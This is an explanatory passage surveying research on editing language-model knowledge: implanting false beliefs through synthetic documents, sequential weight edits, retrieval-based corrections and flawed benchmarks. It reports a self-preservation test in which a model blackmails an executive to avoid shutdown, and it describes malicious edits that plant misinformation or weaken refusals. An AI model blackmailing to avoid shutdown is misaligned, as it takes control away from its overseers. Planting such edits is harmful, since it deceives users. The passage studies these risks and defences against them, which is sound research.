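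The model is tiny, though, and was never trained on ordinary text. It seems not to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and its probabilities broke the rules of logic even before editing. It may also have memorized each person's occupation separately rather than inferring it from their education, in which case editing the school would not change the occupation. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. The result shows that an edit can fail almost completely to spread even when the direct answer is perfect, but the 1% is not an estimate for commercial models.

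### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looked at more than related answers. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, at four levels of plausibility:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
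- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

They compared three ways of implanting each fact. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they broke a long description of the false fact into single-sentence edits. The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), trains the model on generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treat the claim as true. They used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

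One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model used this fact, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, a question that depends on oven temperature without mentioning it. They also asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompted and SDF models mostly answered such questions as if the false facts were true, except for the egregious facts, while AlphaEdit models generally did not.

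The researchers then tested whether the models would keep the false claim under pressure. They told each model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but SDF models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, trained in the same way, noted in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice and then settled on 450°F.

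The egregious facts were less stable. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. The 2024 critique's idea of simulated speakers seems to fit this result, since the same parameters supported both a physicist who used the law and a critic who rejected it.

In their last tests, Slocum and colleagues examined the model's internals. They trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. With both prompting and SDF, the probe usually classed the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. In a harder test on an 8-billion-parameter model, they trained probes specifically to pick out implanted falsehoods while still recognizing true statements. These probes caught most of the false facts. Among those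 implanted with SDF, they missed all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe catches a false fact, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the generated documents use more words of surprise than normal web text and the probe may have detected that instead.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. This may be partly because it was built to replace one object with another, as in "The capital of France is Rome", and these facts came as stories of several paragraphs. More rewordings of each claim did not reliably help. But the story format can't fully explain the poor results, since AlphaEdit also failed on the dependent questions that Gao and colleagues asked about simple facts.

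### Why many documents work better than one edit

Showing the fact in use during training seems to be what matters. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how different they were. More variety hardly affected the model's direct answers but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirect reasoning.

Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. A "teacher" copy of the model receives a background story about the new fact and answers questions that require combining that fact with older knowledge. A "student" copy usually receives only the questions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The student then correctly answered 93.8% of questions that depended on realistic updates. On less plausible edits it reached 89.0%, compared with 36.0% when the training questions asked only for the new fact.

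The 89.0% score fell to 43.6% when the model reasoned step by step. In one case it recalled the implanted marriage between Harry Kendall Thaw and Vishal Bhardwaj, labelled it fictional, and fell back on its original knowledge. Training the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers raised the score to 83.0%. The missing-context problem appeared when the teacher received only a bare statement instead of a story. Its reasoning then sometimes included a note that it was accepting the user's claim despite real-world knowledge, and the student learned to treat the fact the same way.

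Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every training document that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The disclaimers made only the egregious facts harder to implant. But when they trained the model on conversations with instructions to pretend a false fact was true, it did not believe the fact afterward. They suggest that this training changed a role the model could play but not its ordinary answers.

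SDF also harms locality. A model trained on false documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when someone asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data made this less common but didn't eliminate it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found another side effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They asked it whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The average probability of "real" rose from 0.8% in the original model to 34.3% after SDF on a single false fact.

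### Implanting a fact through the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with one. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, and they put each document's fact in a marked field before the text. Afterward they put a new fact in the field and asked the model about it. They counted an answer as belief only if the model used the fact without saying that it came from the prompt.

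By this measure, belief in new facts on simple questions rose from 9% in the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On indirect reasoning and rough estimates, the trained model came close to SDF for most kinds of fact, but it abandoned the new facts far more easily when challenged. In one set of conversations, it still held the false fact after two rebuttals 47% of the time, whereas the original model almost never did. The researchers also translated the model's internal states into words. Words such as "wrong" and "false" appeared when the original model read a false fact, but they almost disappeared after the training.

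The results for the larger Qwen3.6-27B are a reason not to read too much into this. It acted on about 90% of the new facts, but it acted without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behavior, to stop models from citing the prompt. They warn that this may have taught the models not to mention the source without making them believe the fact any more deeply.

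### From facts to conduct and values

AI safety researchers want to implant facts because of how a model might then act. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), by Rowan Wang and colleagues, described the SDF procedure that both later studies build on. According to Sutradhar and Roger, Wang's team used it to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, and to set honeypots, false opportunities that tempt a model into revealing bad behavior. Neither use requires changing the model's goals. A model with false beliefs about chemistry could comply with a weapon maker's request just as readily but give useless instructions, and a honeypot works only if the model's response reveals its existing goals.

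Sutradhar and Roger tested behaviour directly, using a blackmail scenario from earlier work. The model plays Alex, an e-mail assistant at a company, and reads that an executive called Kyle will shut it down at five o'clock and that Kyle is having an affair. They told their trained version of Qwen3.6-27B that this was a real deployment and not a test. Without this fact, the model blackmailed Kyle in 13 of 120 runs. It did so in 8 runs with the fact in the marked field and in 13 with the same text in the ordinary system prompt. These differences are too small to show an effect. The model had seldom suspected a test even without the fact, so there was little to correct. The training itself appears to have mattered far more, since the untrained model resorted to blackmail in 121 of 240 runs and the trained one in 33 of 240.

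Sutradhar and Roger also tried giving the model a goal, to put practical results ahead of ethical concerns. Blackmail rose from 11 to 23 of 60 runs when the goal was an instruction in the system prompt, but only to 14 when it was written in the marked field as a fact about Alex. So a model can apparently take in the statement that Alex has a goal without adopting that goal. This is one preliminary experiment, though, and they do not claim that the model believed what they told it about its own situation.

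Slocum and colleagues say that they studied isolated facts, and that many safety uses may require whole systems of connected beliefs, or beliefs about what is right. Hase and colleagues suggest that editing might one day control moral values and worthy goals too. There are good reasons to doubt that success with facts will carry over to values and goals. The cake fact changed the oven code because the model was already trying to write working code. A fact guides action only when combined with an aim, and the experiments on belief depth did not edit the model's aims. A model can also say that it values honesty and still deceive, so a changed statement is even weaker evidence of a changed value than of a changed factual belief.

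Measuring success would be harder too. There are probes for true and false statements, but no obvious equivalent for what a model cares about. De Cao's retain accuracy counts every change in an unrelated answer as damage, but a developer who wanted to make a model more honest would want its behavior to change in nearly every kind of conversation.

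## Should developers correct deployed models by editing them?

In the conclusions of his 2024 thesis, De Cao called the restriction to single edits a main limitation of his editing work. Real applications need many updates in a row without retraining, and he thought later studies had addressed this problem but not solved it. As an alternative, he preferred models built to be editable, such as a language model with an external memory that people can control. Researchers have since tried both approaches, looking for ways to edit weights more times without damaging the model and ways to keep corrections outside the weights.

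### From five edits to a few thousand

MEND, the rival editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would use and learns only how to transform it. It splits the gradient into smaller factors, which keeps the editor small enough to use even on a model with 11 billion parameters. Because a gradient can cover several examples, MEND can make several edits together, but according to De Cao this works well only for batches of up to about five.

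Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, suspected that the gradient itself was the problem. Different parts of a network may handle different inputs, so the gradient for one question may carry little information about a distant but related one. Their method, SERAC, leaves the model unchanged. It adds a list of edits, a classifier that decides whether a question falls within the scope of one of them, and a small second language model that answers as if that edit were true:

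answer(x) = h(z, x) if g(z, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

Here f is the original model, z is the stored edit most relevant to the question x, g is the classifier's estimate of whether x falls within z's scope, and h is the second model. An edit can also be an instruction. After an edit calling for a positive view of vaccines, a small chatbot whose replies had expressed distrust of them gave replies that praised them.

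MEND failed as completely as KnowledgeEditor in the test of 75 simultaneous edits, while SERAC remained almost perfect. But SERAC's small second model writes every answer that an edit affects, and it receives only one edit at a time, so an answer that depends on two corrections uses only one of them.

AlphaEdit is the best-known attempt to make the weights themselves withstand many edits. Like ROME and MEMIT, it treats an MLP matrix W as a store of keys and values. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys for knowledge worth preserving, and V₀ = WK₀ the values they retrieve. MEMIT adds the damage to these pairs to the error on the new facts and minimizes the total, so it can trade one for the other. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead multiply every change Δ by a matrix P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. It follows that

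(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

whatever Δ is. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so they estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. They compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01, which are directions the sampled keys hardly use, and build P from them. The edit is then the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term installs the new facts, with keys K₁ and values V₁. The second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits, whose keys are Kₚ.

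After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. MEMIT reached 98.6% on GPT-J, so the advantage depends heavily on the model. For similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable than the new one in only 67.9% of cases on Llama 3, down from 89.5% before editing. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, since the eigenvalues are small rather than zero. Facts about similar subjects presumably use some of the directions that the sample left free to edit.

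In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same editing scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time, about chance. By 10,000, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8% and Llama 3 8B to 69.4%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real, so the drop at 5,000 edits is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a precise limit.

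The damage to general ability is clearer. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on yes-or-no reading questions. After about 5,000 edits, its score also dropped sharply on XSTest, a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. A developer could therefore weaken a model's refusals while correcting facts unrelated to safety.

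AlphaEdit also does not work on every model design. It succeeded in 99.8% of CounterFact edits on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan trace the failure to a step in Gemma 2 that rescales each MLP layer's output before the model uses it, which may alter the change AlphaEdit calculated. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 too, but the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to chance, so it is hard to attribute that failure to the editing.

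Newer methods control when an edit takes effect. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, give each edit a write direction, which carries the new fact, and an address, which determines when to use it. For a layer input h, the output becomes

Wh + U·g(h)

where the columns of U are the write directions and g(h) is a list of gates, one per edit. A gate stays at zero unless h matches that edit's address. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 839 to 1,301 edits in each, ALOE gave the new answer to 95.5% to 99.9% of the edited questions and kept at least 98.1% of unrelated answers stable.

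But it handled only 21.7% to 47.2% of rewordings. In a sample from one edited model, the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original wording and 0.057 for rewordings. In the same tests, Llama 3.1 8B edited with AlphaEdit answered 80% to 90% of rewordings correctly, but only 33% to 58% of its unrelated answers stayed stable. After a thousand edits, it is still hard to achieve both De Cao's equivalence accuracy and his retain accuracy.

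*ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports stable results over 1,000 successive updates to models that process images as well as text. The method freezes the original weights and trains a copy of one matrix, steering each new change away from directions that earlier edits used. The model uses the copy only for questions that resemble a stored edit. So even some methods that edit weights now keep the original model intact and switch between the original and edited weights, which is close to what De Cao recommended.

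### How realistic are the tests?

CounterFact replaces true answers with false ones, but a repair has to replace false answers with true ones. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, therefore built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections. For each model, they used only the questions it got wrong. One question is whom Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola). They edited Llama 2 7B to correct one wrong answer at a time, starting from the original model for each edit, and then asked the question again.

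The edited models answered correctly 38.5% of the time on average across six methods, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, and GRACE 1.2%.

Turning false answers into true ones explains little of this drop. When Yang and colleagues scored the methods in the same realistic way on the older data sets, the averages over three models were 55.7% for CounterFact and 43.8% for zsRE. Under the usual scoring, all three data sets gave about 96%. They found four faults in that scoring:

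- Testers use the same bare prompt for the edit and the test, without the instructions that normally surround a question.
- They feed the model the correct earlier words of the answer at every step, a practice called teacher forcing, so an early mistake cannot derail the rest.
- They cut the output off at the length of the right answer.
- They count matching tokens, which gives credit for partly wrong answers.

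The cut-off can hide serious errors. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, replied that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The usual test would have marked this correct because the first two words match the expected answer. Letting answers run to their natural end lowered ROME's score on Llama 3 8B from 78.3% to 55.6%.

The team then made 1,000 edits one after another, which is closer to how a company would receive corrections. Five of the six methods became nearly useless, with an average of 9.3% of answers correct. FT-M still gave the right answer 40.5% of the time, but on Llama 3 8B almost none of its answers to unrelated questions remained correct. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method exceeded 30% at any batch size.

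AlphaEdit was not among the six methods, but Suresh and Hariharan noticed that models edited with it wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores matched the published ones. They could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

Locality tests also have problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 zsRE locality questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the data set, so for the other two-thirds the test was checking whether an edit had preserved knowledge the model never had. Even where model and data set agreed, the model's wording matched exactly only 0.5% of the time.

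Teacher forcing also makes the score insensitive to whether the model knows the answer. The model predicted 40.6% of the tokens correctly when it knew the answer and 37.6% when it did not. Once a model has been given "Massachusetts", for example, "Institute of Technology" is easy to guess whatever the question was.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit instead of checking them against reference answers. De Cao had already done this in 2021 with his retain accuracy metric and KL limit, and some of the later evidence on locality is weaker than his because researchers dropped this comparison.

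Standard tests also miss damage to how a model reasons. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, edited Vision-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning about an image in a fixed format before answering. After a single edit by fine-tuning, by LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation) or by a method called WISE, none of its outputs kept the format. With WISE, 68% of the outputs degenerated into repetition or garbled text. Testing with teacher forcing detected none of this, because the tester supplies the answer and the model doesn't generate any reasoning.

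Some of the other failures Huang and colleagues report are less troubling. In one case, the edit contained the claim that a photograph of the central library of Mexico's national university showed Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognized the library and rejected the claim. They count this as a failed edit, but a developer would usually want a model to rely on the photograph.

### The case for keeping facts outside the model

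Yuval Pinter and Michael Elhadad object to editing as a general remedy in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (2023). They argue that language models learn to produce likely text, which doesn't make them reliable stores of facts. Correcting facts one by one cannot change that, and it may encourage people to trust models for facts when they should not. Pinter and Elhadad favor systems that retrieve facts from an outside source, and methods that tie a model's statements to identifiable texts. They accept that editing can help researchers understand how models work.

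The results on successive edits support the practical side of this argument, since a few thousand corrections cover very little of what a large model can get wrong. The argument is weaker when a developer needs to fix one damaging falsehood.

Defenders of editing can reply that supplying the right document doesn't always correct the answer. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2022 that models do not always follow the text in their prompts. Huang and colleagues put the new fact in Vision-R1's prompt and showed the model a different photograph of the same subject. The model relied on the fact 57.2% of the time when the image was compatible with it and 10.8% when the image contradicted it, though in the contradictory cases the model again had good reason to doubt the fact.

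Errors that persist in the weights do not necessarily require a change to the weights. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, store new facts as text and use a small classifier to choose which ones bear on a question. Their method, LightEdit, adds the chosen facts to the prompt and makes the old answer less likely. In their example, the model's training favors "Illinois Institute of Technology" as a man's employer, while the stored fact is "University of Michigan". For the first token of the answer, LightEdit computes

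adjusted score = log p(token | new fact, question) − α · log p(old answer's first token | subject, relation)

and applies the subtraction to the token that would begin the old answer. The number α sets how strongly to suppress it. After a sequence of zsRE edits, LightEdit answered 95.4% of the edited questions and 94.8% of the rewordings correctly, and 99.7% of unrelated answers stayed the same. AlphaEdit scored 91.4%, 57.3% and 37.9%.

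Retrieval fails when the system selects the wrong fact or misses the right one. Jung and colleagues found that RECIPE, an earlier retrieval method, did much worse on data sets other than the one it was trained on. In Huang and colleagues' retrieval system, the stored facts left reasoning and answers unaffected in 97.6% of unrelated text questions but only 68.1% of unrelated image questions.

The main ways to correct a model compare roughly as follows.

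| Method | Cost | Reach | Undoing a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Very high | Whatever the model learns from the corrected text | Return to the old model or train again |
| Fine-tuning on many varied documents | A training run for each set of facts | Broad use of the new fact, with some spillover into other topics | Return to the old weights |
| Editing weights | Low per edit, after any preparation | The question and often its rewordings, seldom its consequences | Return to the old weights and redo later edits |
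| Retrieval or external memory | A stored entry, plus a search for every question | Questions that the system matches to the entry | Delete the entry |

Undoing one weight edit among many is hard. AlphaEdit calculates each change from the weights left by all earlier edits. If a developer subtracts an early change Δ₁, a later fact with key k retrieves v − Δ₁k instead of its intended value v. The error is small only if the two facts barely interact. However, a weight edit is part of the model, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its external memory. Retrieving corrections from memory also leaves the old knowledge in the model, so it cannot replace unlearning.

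Researchers at Amazon's Alexa AI wrote in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) that developers commonly corrected a model by retraining it on data that included the corrections, fine-tuning it, or writing rules by hand to overrule it on problem cases. A rule is easy to add and delete, but it can fail when somebody rephrases the question. Mazzia and colleagues regarded these methods as workarounds that editing might replace. The tests by Yang's team, by Suresh and Hariharan, and of ALOE used research copies of open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the papers on these tests reports a developer correcting a production model by editing it.

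### Malicious edits

The difficulty of making many edits gives little protection against misuse, because an attacker may need only one. In *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025), Paul Youssef and colleagues point out that editing is effective, hard to notice and takes little computing power, and that the tools are freely available. People can also download an open model, alter it and upload it again without anyone checking the changes.

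Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark of such attacks that covers misinformation, bias and unsafe behavior. They also summarize earlier research in which a few edits weakened a model's refusals, small edits made it more biased, and false facts spread from one AI agent to others. In their own tests on Llama 3 8B, ROME raised the share of questions to which the model gave the attacker's answer from 22.0% to 99.1%. On questions that required the model to apply the planted fact, the share rose from 22.1% to 58.4%.

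Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious edits are hard to detect because they largely preserve a model's general abilities. Their locality scores only partly support this. Llama 3 8B scored 41.7% on locality after the ROME edits, and broad testing could reveal that much damage. A single careful edit would be much harder to find by questioning the model, since a tester would have to guess which fact the attacker had changed.

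Inspecting the weights is more promising. Anyone with the publisher's original file can compare a suspect copy against it and, if they differ, go back to the original. An edit may be detectable even without that file. In *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits* (2025), Youssef and colleagues found that ROME leaves recognizable patterns in the matrix it changes. They used these patterns to infer the planted answer and, in most cases, to recover the model's original one. Their method relies on ROME's change being rank-one, so it may not work against other editing methods or ordinary fine-tuning.
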